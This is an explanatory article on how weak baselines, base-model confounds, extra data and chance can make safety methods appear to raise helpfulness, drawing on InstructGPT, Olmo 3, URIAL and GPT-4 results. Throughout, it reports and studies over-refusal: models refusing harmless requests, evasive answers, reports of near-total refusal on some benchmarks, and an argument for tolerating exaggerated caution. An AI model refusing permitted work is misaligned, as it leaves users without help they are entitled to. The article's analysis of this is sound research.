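# Weak baselines and base-model confounds in claims that safety methods also raise helpfulness

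## What it means for a safety method to raise helpfulness too

Companies that build large language models train them to be helpful, which means serving the user's request well, and harmless, which means neither causing harm nor assisting it. Researchers have long expected these goals to conflict somewhat, because a model that refuses more requests usually serves fewer. Yet many papers and product announcements report a joint gain, in which a safety method made a model both less harmful and more helpful. The strength of the evidence for a joint gain depends on which model the researchers used for comparison.

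*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), which OpenAI published in August 2025, describes a training method that rewards a model for giving as much help as the company's safety policy allows. Older training had taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. Yuan and colleagues reported that the new method "improves safety" and "substantially increases model helpfulness".

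A claim that a safety method also raises helpfulness depends on which models are compared. One comparison set GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, against o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of head-to-head comparisons and o3 in 32%. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could have contributed to these gains. OpenAI therefore trained a second pair of models that differed only in their safety training. Reviewers rated 90% of responses safe under the new method and 87% under the old, which Yuan and colleagues treated as a match. They found the new method's responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old method's in 30%, a margin of 23 points, against 24 in the first comparison.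 Many reports that a method improves both safety and helpfulness don't include a matched pair like this.

### Where safety enters training

A language model goes through several stages of training before it works as an assistant, and a comparison can start from any of them. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released its data and intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the model first learned, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter rounds followed, one on selected material such as mathematics and code and one on long documents. The result is the base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant.

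The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example responses. They then use preference training to teach it to favour better responses over worse ones. The classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They asked people to rank several outputs for the same prompt, trained a reward model to predict those rankings, and trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The Olmo team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning.

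Models usually get their safety training during SFT and preference training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of Olmo 3's data in which one safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplied 10,957 of about 2.1 million SFT examples and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the model's safety at each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the seven-billion-parameter (7B) base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After SFT for the Instruct version, the rate was 3.0%. It rose again with preference training and was 3.9% in the final model. So a researcher who tests a new safety method on a base model starts with a rate of unsafe answers that ordinary SFT would already have greatly reduced.

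Some developers may introduce safety interventions during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that doing so reduced capability only slightly, and that models that received the interventions early complied slightly more often with benign requests.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the costs of safety

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic gave early working definitions of "helpful" and "harmless". A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details, and redirects ill-informed requests. If a user wants to build a website in assembly language, it might suggest a different approach. A harmless model avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to aid a dangerous act such as building a bomb. In experiments,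 researchers measure both qualities with scores from human raters, a grading model or a benchmark.

An evasive response avoids the question without explanation, as in "I can't answer that". *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a non-evasive refusal, in which the model declines to help a user hack into a neighbour's wifi but explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might bring legal trouble. Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that is safe to answer. *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts that tests for over-refusal, includes questions about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model can be evasive without over-refusing, for example by answering the wifi request with only "no".

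The alignment tax is the loss of capability or usefulness that alignment training causes. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it by subtraction:

alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after it

For example, *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that plain safety SFT made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that already had assistant training, worse at mathematics and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 53.4 to 40.4, and its compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

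A negative result means that training improved the score, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment methods do this. But the same method can give opposite signs depending on whether the "before" score comes from a base model or a finished assistant. The method used for comparison matters just as much. The new method in *PolicyAlign* scored 54.2 on MATH500, 13.8 points higher than plain safety SFT but only 0.8 points higher than the model before any of this training.

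### Why the two goals seemed to conflict

Some conflict between helpfulness and safety is unavoidable. As Askell and colleagues noted, a user may ask for help with something that would hurt other people, and no response can give that user everything they want and also keep others safe.

The way researchers collected ratings seems to have made matters worse. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers gave the model ordinary tasks and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful response. Models trained mainly to predict one set of judgments did much worse than chance on the other, which suggests that raters rewarded in one setting what they penalised in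 the other. Training on both datasets reduced the problem, and larger models handled the mixture better. Still, the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable query could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

Safety training can also teach a model to refuse requests because of harmless wording. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a model trained on harmful queries paired with refusals learns to associate refusal with cues in the wording, some of which are harmless. The word "kill" is a likely example. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models may still reject harmless queries even when every training example is labeled correctly.

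Recent evidence suggests that safety and helpfulness also conflict in AI agents, which act through software tools and can therefore do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to train four open-weight models for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, and for both at once. The models were tested on simulated tasks such as freeing disk space, where a careless agent might delete important files. Across all the training configurations, safety and helpfulness scores fell close to a single downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and training for both goals at once only produced another point on that line.

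The scoring did not make this result inevitable. The two scores were almost unrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01), and some examples scored well on both, such as those in which an agent gathered information and then offered the user clear options before acting. The models did not learn to behave that way. Plaut used only standard DPO, and methods designed for several objectives might do better.

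### How a method could improve both

A real gain in both safety and helpfulness could come from distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones more accurately. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a classifier, separate from Claude Fable 5, that screens biology requests and diverts risky ones to a less capable model. After consulting experts, Anthropic retrained the classifier on updated data. The new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content (material with both legitimate and dangerous applications), but it blocks far fewer benign questions.

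A method can also improve the responses to requests that a model should not fulfil. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that tries to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI's safe-completion training works partly in this way. For each response, one grading model assigns a safety score *s* and another a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

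*r* = *h* × *s*

A complete answer that seriously violates the policy earns nothing, since *s* is 0. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, since *h* is low. A refusal that includes an explanation and a useful alternative might, for example, score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so earn 0.6.

Much of OpenAI's gain came from malicious prompts. In the matched pair, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for those prompts, but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones. The scale gives a hard refusal 1, safety education 2, and partial help or concrete alternatives 3, so part of the gain reflects a decision to count explanations and alternatives as help. That seems reasonable, though a user who wanted working instructions for a crime would not consider the model more helpful.

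### Pareto improvements and frontiers

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. For language models, that means improving helpfulness or harmlessness without reducing the other. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

Ettinger and colleagues report scores that illustrate this. AlpacaEval 2, the helpfulness measure here, uses a grading model to compare answers with those of a reference model. Higher scores are better in both columns.

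| Olmo Instruct version | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, after SFT | 21.8 | 89.5 |
| 7B, after preference training | 43.3 | 89.9 |
| 7B, final | 40.9 | 87.6 |
| 32B, after SFT | 42.2 | 92.1 |
| 32B, after preference training | 69.7 | 88.9 |
| 32B, final | 59.8 | 89.5 |

For the 7B model, preference training was a Pareto improvement on SFT, but safety rose by only 0.4 points. Latif and colleagues tested the same versions with other prompts and a different judge, and found that preference training made the model less safe. In the table, preference training made the 32B model much more helpful but somewhat less safe. All three 32B versions are on that model's frontier, because none beats another on both helpfulness and safety.

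The table also contains a joint gain that no safety method produced. The 32B model after SFT beats the final 7B model on both measures, even though the 7B model had been through more stages of training. Someone who compared only those two rows, and knew only that the models' safety training differed, might wrongly attribute the gain to that difference.

### Which comparisons to doubt, and why it matters

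Comparisons with four kinds of baseline deserve particular suspicion. An untuned model, such as the GPT-3 model that Ouyang and colleagues compared with InstructGPT, has not been trained to act as an assistant, so almost any assistant training will make it more helpful. An evasive assistant, such as the one that preceded Constitutional AI, is easy to improve on with any method that stops rewarding evasion. A weak open model, such as Alpaca-7B from 2023, has so much room to improve that gains on it may not carry over to a well-trained model. A previous product generation usually differs from its successor in far more than safety training. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has this problem when it reports better safety and tone than Gemini 3.0 Pro, with few unjustified refusals.

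New models do not always do better in product comparisons. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on a set of coding-related cybersecurity tests, but also refused more harmless ones.

Developers need to know whether safety reduces usefulness because their customers notice when it does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, covers outside tests of Claude Fable 5. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks of economically useful work, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The model refused about 35% on a test of long agentic tasks.

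Researchers need to know which methods are worth building on, and a helpfulness gain that came from a poor baseline will disappoint anyone who tries to reproduce it on a better model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence on alignment taxes supports measuring safety and usefulness together and does not justify assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both by counting over-refusals and harmful answers in the same audit.

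A regulator who requires safety training needs little defence for the rule unless the training makes models less helpful, in which case someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable. *XSTest* argues for tolerating some exaggerated caution where it makes a model significantly safer, since a needless refusal does not obviously cause harm in itself. But a regulator who relies on comparisons with untuned or evasive models is likely to underestimate how much helpfulness is lost.

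## How a comparison can credit a method with gains it did not cause

Saying that a safety method raised a model's helpfulness is a causal claim. The method's effect is the difference between the model's actual helpfulness score and the score the same model would have received if its developer had used the old method and left everything else unchanged.

The right model for comparison usually doesn't exist. A developer would have to train a second copy of its model with the old method just to measure it, which is expensive for a large commercial model, so many comparisons use a different model instead.

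Researchers who study benchmarks face a similar problem when test questions leak into a model's training data. Finding the leak doesn't show how much it raised the score. To measure that, *LeakScale* (2026) controls which training runs include the leaked material, keeps the rest of the training the same, and compares the scores. Researchers can measure the effect of a safety method in the same way.

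### A worked example

Suppose a company releases an assistant that combines a new base model with a new safety method. The scores below are invented. Each cell lists harmlessness first and helpfulness second, and higher is better for both.

| | Old safety method | New safety method |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 60, 50 | 64, 48 |
| New base model | 70, 66 | 75, 64 |

The company compares its new assistant (75 for harmlessness, 64 for helpfulness) with its previous one (60 and 50) and announces that harmlessness rose by 15 points and helpfulness by 14. But the new method raises harmlessness by 4 points on the old base model and 5 on the new one, and it lowers helpfulness by 2 points on both. The whole gain in helpfulness came from the new base model. Readers couldn't know this from the two published results alone, because a method that really added 15 and 14 points would produce the same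 scores.

With all four results, the headline gain can be split into a base effect and a method effect. One way is to change the base model first and the method second:

harmlessness: 15 = (70 − 60) + (75 − 70) = 10 from the base + 5 from the method

helpfulness: 14 = (66 − 50) + (64 − 66) = 16 from the base − 2 from the method

Changing the method first gives a slightly different answer:

harmlessness: 15 = (64 − 60) + (75 − 64) = 4 from the method + 11 from the base

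helpfulness: 14 = (48 − 50) + (64 − 48) = −2 from the method + 16 from the base

The two orders agree on helpfulness but disagree by one point on harmlessness. That point is an interaction: the method worked slightly better on the new base model than on the old one. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends reporting the interaction separately:

interaction = 75 − 70 − 64 + 60 = 1

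Harmlessness then rose by 10 points from the base model alone, 4 from the method alone and 1 from the two combined. Naszodi compares this joint part to a cup of instant coffee. The coffee needs both powder and water, so it would be arbitrary to credit the pleasure of drinking it to either one.

The interaction between two factors can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Naszodi separated the effects of people's preferences and the supply of educated partners on changes in the share of couples with equal education. In Romania between 1977 and 1992, the estimated effect of preferences was negative on its own but positive once it included the interaction with supply.

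A safety method could behave in the same way. Suppose that the new base model with the old method had scored 60 for helpfulness instead of 66. The new method would then lower helpfulness by 2 points on the old base and raise it by 4 on the new one. No single number could describe its effect, because it would be a trade-off on one model and a joint gain on the other. The method's effect on the assistant that the company released, which uses the new base, would be the gain of 4. The loss of 2 would matter to a researcher who planned to use the method on the old base.

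There is good evidence that training improvements interact. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing power several innovations in language-model training saved. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older type of network, but the combined saving was only 7.9-fold. In alignment training, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that its method gave limited gains on two eight-billion-parameter models, whose answers consistently became less accurate as they got shorter.

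Published work rarely tests both base models with both kinds of safety training. OpenAI's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 Thinking changes both the model and the training, from refusal training to safe-completion training. OpenAI also isolates the effect of safe-completion training with a matched pair, but that pair uses a third model with a setup like o4-mini's. So there is still no result for GPT-5 with the older refusal training.

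### Extra data and compute

Even when two models share a base, the new method may come with more training data, or with data that better suits the test. If researchers add both thousands of carefully written answers and a new training objective, then compare the result with the original model, they can't tell which change helped. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticised papers that proposed many changes without ablation studies, which remove or alter one component at a time to see what it contributes.

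Changing the training data can have a large effect even when the method stays the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The experiment kept the training budget fixed and raised the share of Arena data in supervised fine-tuning from zero to 30% and then 70%. Win rates on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely tracks the website's results, rose by an estimated 112% in relative terms. Other tasks benefited little. A safety dataset might raise a helpfulness score in much the same way if its answers happen to suit the helpfulness grader.

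*Fixing It in Post* (2025) argues that a model's performance after SFT depends largely on the data mixture and less on the details of the algorithm. The paper's mixture beat two established ones under both SFT and DPO.

The natural control is to train the baseline on the same extra examples in the ordinary way. This doesn't work when the method being tested is the data itself, such as a better way to write safety examples, but researchers can still match the number of examples and the amount of training.

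Another control separates the effect of the new data's content from the effect of further training itself. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that training a small Llama model on ordinary questions and answers made it comply with more harmful requests. When they repeated the training with the same questions but with answers the model itself had written, harmful compliance was much lower, which suggests that the new content caused most of the increase.

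A method that needs extra compute should also be compared with a baseline that uses the same compute in another way. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, studied specialised methods for training one network on several competing tasks. Many of these methods compute a separate update for each task, which cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. When the researchers trained a deeper network in the ordinary way, at a similar speed to these slower methods, it gave consistently better trade-offs between the tasks.

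### Baselines inside their own frontier

A developer who trains for two goals usually has to choose how much each one counts. In the simplest approach, called scalarization, training maximises a weighted sum:

*w* × helpfulness reward + (1 − *w*) × harmlessness reward

Training a series of models with different values of *w* traces a curve from very helpful models to very cautious ones. A published baseline is normally one of these models, and a new method can beat that model without beating the curve.

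A baseline trained on a weighted sum of two rewards can fall well inside its own frontier. Training may stop short of the maximum because of a poor learning rate (the size of each update), and scores on new prompts don't follow the training reward exactly. If training did find the true maximum for a weight between 0 and 1, the baseline would lie on the frontier, because any model that scored higher on both rewards would also have a higher weighted sum.

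Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a baseline with equal weights scores 70 for harmlessness and 60 for helpfulness, and a new method scores 74 and 63. If the baseline would have scored 76 and 65 with *w* set to 0.4, the new method scores higher on both only because the baseline's weights were badly chosen.

Xin and colleagues found this problem in multi-task research. They trained 54 models to translate English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and trying six learning rates for each share. Specialised methods meant to reduce conflict between tasks only produced points on the trade-off frontier that these fixed shares had already traced. With French and Romanian, a mix of roughly 30 to 70 beat all of the specialised methods on both languages. In a test on street scenes, most of the best trade-offs gave one of the two tasks a weight below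 0.2, so equal weights would probably have been a weak baseline.

They also collected published error rates on a dataset of celebrity faces. The rate reported for the fixed-weight baseline ranged from 8.71 to 9.99 across papers. One of those papers reported 8.52 for its new method and 8.71 for the baseline. That 0.19 gap is far smaller than the 1.28 spread in the baseline's reported rates.

These results don't show that fixed weights are always enough. Xin and colleagues tested only supervised learning and left reinforcement learning, on which RLHF depends, as an open question. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that fixed weights can't reach every optimal trade-off, even for simple linear models. The 2025 work on dynamic reward weighting reports that changing the weights during training consistently beat fixed weights on language models, though the gains were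 limited on the two models mentioned above. So a new method may well get beyond the old frontier, but comparing it with a single baseline can't show that it has. *Safe RLHF*, which limits harm through a constraint, does compare its method with a sweep of fixed weights.

### How often chance produces a joint gain

Suppose that a new method has no effect at all, so that any change in the scores is random. If the errors are symmetric, each score is as likely to rise as to fall. If the errors are also independent, the probability that both rise is:

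1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

One in four comparisons of a useless method would show gains in both safety and helpfulness. If twenty research teams each tested such a method, about five could report that it improved both.

Errors in the two scores may well be related. A lucky training run could produce a model better at everything, which makes false joint gains more common. A run that happens to produce a more cautious model raises harmlessness but lowers helpfulness, which makes them rarer. For normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.5 raises the probability of a false joint gain to one in three, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to one in six.

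The problem gets worse when developers report the best of many checkpoints, or versions of a model saved during training, as they often do. Suppose five checkpoints are truly no better than the baseline, their errors are independent, and the baseline's score is known exactly. Each checkpoint has a 1/4 chance of showing a joint gain, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%. If the baseline's score is as noisy as the others, the chance is 59%, because a baseline that scores high by chance makes all five checkpoints look worse. Checkpoints from a single training run resemble each other, so the real figure will often be lower, though still above one in four.

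Safety test results can vary considerably from one training run to the next. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. In the most extreme case, the resulting models complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. If a method seems to reduce harmful compliance by five points in a single run, the seed could easily be the cause.

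Generating the answers adds more noise. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each, with different seeds and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received a different verdict at least once, such as a refusal in one run and partial help in another. Many of these changes cancel out in an average over hundreds of prompts, but they can shift the result of a small test. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two runs of the same safety configuration on ten prompts. The refusal rate after an attack was 20% in one run and 40% in the other, a difference of two responses.

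The bias from reporting a winner is well documented for general benchmarks. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that reporting the winner consistently overstated performance. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that luck had inflated the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, by 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a more direct test, in which researchers secretly entered the same model in Chatbot Arena twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

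### What a fair test requires

A fair test starts with two copies of the same model. Researchers should also say exactly which model it is, since the word "base" can mislead. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), "base" refers to a model that had already been trained to follow instructions. The same paper sets a good example when it compares its small trained model with larger and newer ones, by stating that the models differ in size, pretraining and inference settings.

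Researchers should then give both copies the same amount of data and compute, and put equal effort into tuning them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a baseline as an experimental control and recommends stating the tuning budget, for example 30 validation runs for every algorithm. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, asks researchers to explain how they trained and optimised their baselines. Without these details, readers can't tell whether an old method did badly because it is weak or because it was poorly tuned.

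Researchers should vary the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for both methods and compare the resulting frontiers. A method is better over some range if it gives more helpfulness at the same level of harmlessness. *PARM* (2025) compares its method with others this way and trains several of the rival models under the same settings. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) also fixes how far each trained model may drift from the starting model, so that no method gains an advantage by changing the model more. Its method did not beat standard training when the model gave one answer per prompt. It moved the frontier outward only when the system generated several answers and chose the best. A single headline score would not have shown that the gain depended on this condition.

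Finally, researchers should repeat the whole experiment, including training each version several times, because generating new answers from one trained model measures only the variation from sampling. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that many reported gains in mathematics disappeared on re-testing, and it recommends at least ten evaluation seeds for small benchmarks. Repetition doesn't make up for poor tuning, however. Xin and colleagues found that trying only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the seed. Researchers who select the best checkpoint should do so on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

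Few teams can afford to do all of this for a large model. A smaller matched experiment is a reasonable substitute, though because of the interaction problem, its result may not hold exactly for the large model.

### When the total effect is what matters

A company choosing between the old model and the new one for its customers doesn't need to know whether the improvement came from the base model or the safety method. In the worked example, the company would get 15 more points of harmlessness and 14 more of helpfulness either way, and that total effect is the right basis for its decision. It still needs to consider chance and selective reporting, which can inflate a total effect as easily as a method effect.

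Whether the method caused the gain matters to people who will use it without the rest of the product. Suppose another developer with the old base model reads the announcement and adopts the new safety method, hoping to gain 14 points of helpfulness. Its assistant's helpfulness score would fall from 50 to 48.

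## Comparisons with models that had no assistant training

Aligned models are usually more useful than the untuned models they came from, and some researchers argue that this gain justifies the effort of alignment. But the gain may have nothing to do with safety training, because an untuned model has only learned to continue text and may not answer a request at all. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story prompts. Newer base models can do the same. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows the base version of Ministral 3, a small open model, continuing an instruction as ordinary text, while the Instruct version answers it.

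### InstructGPT and its baselines

The best-known result of this kind comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to compare outputs, mostly for prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers concluded that RLHF had improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size had. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

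They also compared the largest InstructGPT model with several baselines of the same size:

| Baseline (175B) | Raters preferred InstructGPT | What the contrast measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% | All the training, including learning to answer at all |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% | What training adds to a good prompt |
| GPT-3 after SFT | 73% | What preference training adds to imitation |
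| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% | What this training adds to tuning on public tasks |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% | The same, with a second set of public tasks |

The prompt came from a small competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. Adding the winning text to the GPT-3 baseline cut the odds in InstructGPT's favour from about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1.

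The SFT model is the best baseline for judging preference training because that training started from it. But the later stages used tens of thousands of additional prompts, so the comparison also includes the effect of more data. FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tasks written as instructions. Training GPT-3 on about a million examples from either one improved it only about as much as the good prompt did. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was partly because these collections favour tasks that are easy to score, whereas customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

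The test prompts probably favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, as the researchers acknowledged. But the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, so the gain in helpfulness looks real.

The comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 is weak evidence about safety training, because InstructGPT had hardly any. Raters prioritized helpfulness when they produced the training data, and Bai and colleagues noted in Anthropic's April 2022 paper on helpful and harmless assistants that InstructGPT's training did not cover harmlessness. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. These results suggest that InstructGPT had become better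 at following instructions, including harmful ones.

RLHF also lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, an effect known as an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage reduced these losses but did not eliminate them.

### Standard benchmarks and model size

The April 2022 Anthropic paper is more relevant to safety, because its RLHF training covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Bai and colleagues asked whether such training compromises a large model's capabilities, and answered with "an almost-categorical no". They compared RLHF models with untuned ones of up to 52 billion parameters, using average accuracy on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion.

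When the prompt contained only the question, RLHF made small models worse but improved the 13B and 52B models. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the two large RLHF models did about as well as their untuned versions.

This suggests that the large models' gain came mostly from recognising what the question asked for. Worked examples give an untuned model the same information, so if RLHF had added knowledge or reasoning ability, some of its advantage should have remained with examples in the prompt. Similarly, when RLHF improved the programming ability of models already tuned on code, Bai and colleagues presumed this was because the models had become better at following instructions in general.

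The set-up may partly explain the difference between small and large models. The human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so it may have suited models of that size best. The multiple-choice format, which listed the possible answers, also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

Large models could go through harmlessness training without losing accuracy on these tests, which is still good news. But the tests consist mainly of harmless questions with fixed answers, so they would not have detected the evasiveness that the same project's assistants showed in conversation.

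### How much a prompt recovers

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic considered unprompted models a poor baseline for conversation and left them out of the human comparisons in their 2021 paper because they were "very unlikely to keep to the format of the dialogue". They instead used a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant.

None of the conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt also reduced toxicity, and it made the 13B and 52B models better at writing Python, though it made smaller ones worse at it. So large models could get an "alignment bonus" without training for alignment. Askell and colleagues then trained models to behave as if the prompt were always present. Bai and colleagues used one of these models as the reference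 point for their human ratings, which makes those ratings a fairer test than the benchmark comparison.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, showed how much a short prompt could improve a base model's answers. Their method, URIAL, puts rules and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all, before the user's question. They compared it with a bare question-and-answer template and with Meta's chat models, which had gone through SFT and RLHF. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5.

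| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base, template only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B base, template only | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70B base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 4.50 | 5.00 |

The chat model scored 0.80 points higher on helpfulness and 3.50 higher on safety than the 70B base model with the plain template. Against the same base model prompted with URIAL, it scored 0.22 lower on helpfulness and 0.04 higher on safety. Whether the chat model shows a joint gain or a trade-off therefore depends on the prompt given to the base model. Lin and colleagues also found that the chat model refused some harmless questions, including a request for a plot twist in a murder mystery.

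URIAL is a safety intervention too. Its rules mention harmlessness, and one of its examples is a response to a user who wants to torture a friend. Lin and colleagues also tried eight examples, including another on safety. This raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered its helpfulness from 4.22 to 4.08, so prompts can evidently produce a trade-off too.

Prompting a base model worked nearly as well as tuning for Llama-2-70B, but not for two stronger models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested base models prompted with URIAL on MT-Bench, a test with a question and a follow-up, scored out of 10. Llama-2-70B scored 7.11 with URIAL, against 7.20 for its tuned version. The GPT-4 base model scored 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for GPT-4, and Llama-3-70B scored 6.40, against 8.74 for its tuned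 version.

Much of GPT-4's advantage came from the follow-up questions, where it scored 9.03 against 5.04. On the first question it scored 8.96 against 7.96. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, which probably put the base models at a disadvantage. Using two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding many more single-turn examples did not close the gap with tuned models, because the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

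The settings used to generate text mattered almost as much as the examples. With URIAL's settings, which always pick the most likely next token and penalise repetition, the Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on the first question with no examples. URIAL's examples raised this only to 7.00, and the tuned version scored 8.06. A base model run at more random settings did much worse, while the tuned model's score barely changed. Researchers who use the same settings for both models can therefore make the base model look less capable than it is.

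This sensitivity is still a problem. *Alignment Pretraining* averages its base-model results over several prompts and both orders of the answer options because some prompts pushed models strongly towards "A" or "B". Underreported base-model scores have caused similar problems in research on reasoning.

### GPT-4 and its base version

*The case for a negative alignment tax* applies the argument to a frontier model, describing GPT-4 as "far more useful and far more aligned than gpt-4-base". This is the opposite of what we would expect if there were an alignment tax. But it counts against a tax only if GPT-4 is more useful and more aligned than its base version and the alignment caused the extra usefulness.

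GPT-4 is more useful in conversation, as the MT-Bench scores show. The evidence from tests of knowledge is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions, and 74.0% after RLHF. OpenAI didn't compare written answers, because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's base model generally did better than the released model, by about 3–5%. On practice questions for Step 2 of the US medical licensing exam, without worked examples, the base model scored 90.6% and the released model 84.8%. OpenAI also found that post-training made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were correct.

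The claim that GPT-4 is more aligned is easier to accept. Post-training greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, although OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained any of the questions. The released model also refused dangerous requests that an early version had answered.

The causal claim is the weak one because comparing the base model with the released GPT-4 measures the combined effect of several changes. Between the two, OpenAI taught the model to follow instructions, trained it on human preferences and added rewards for safety.

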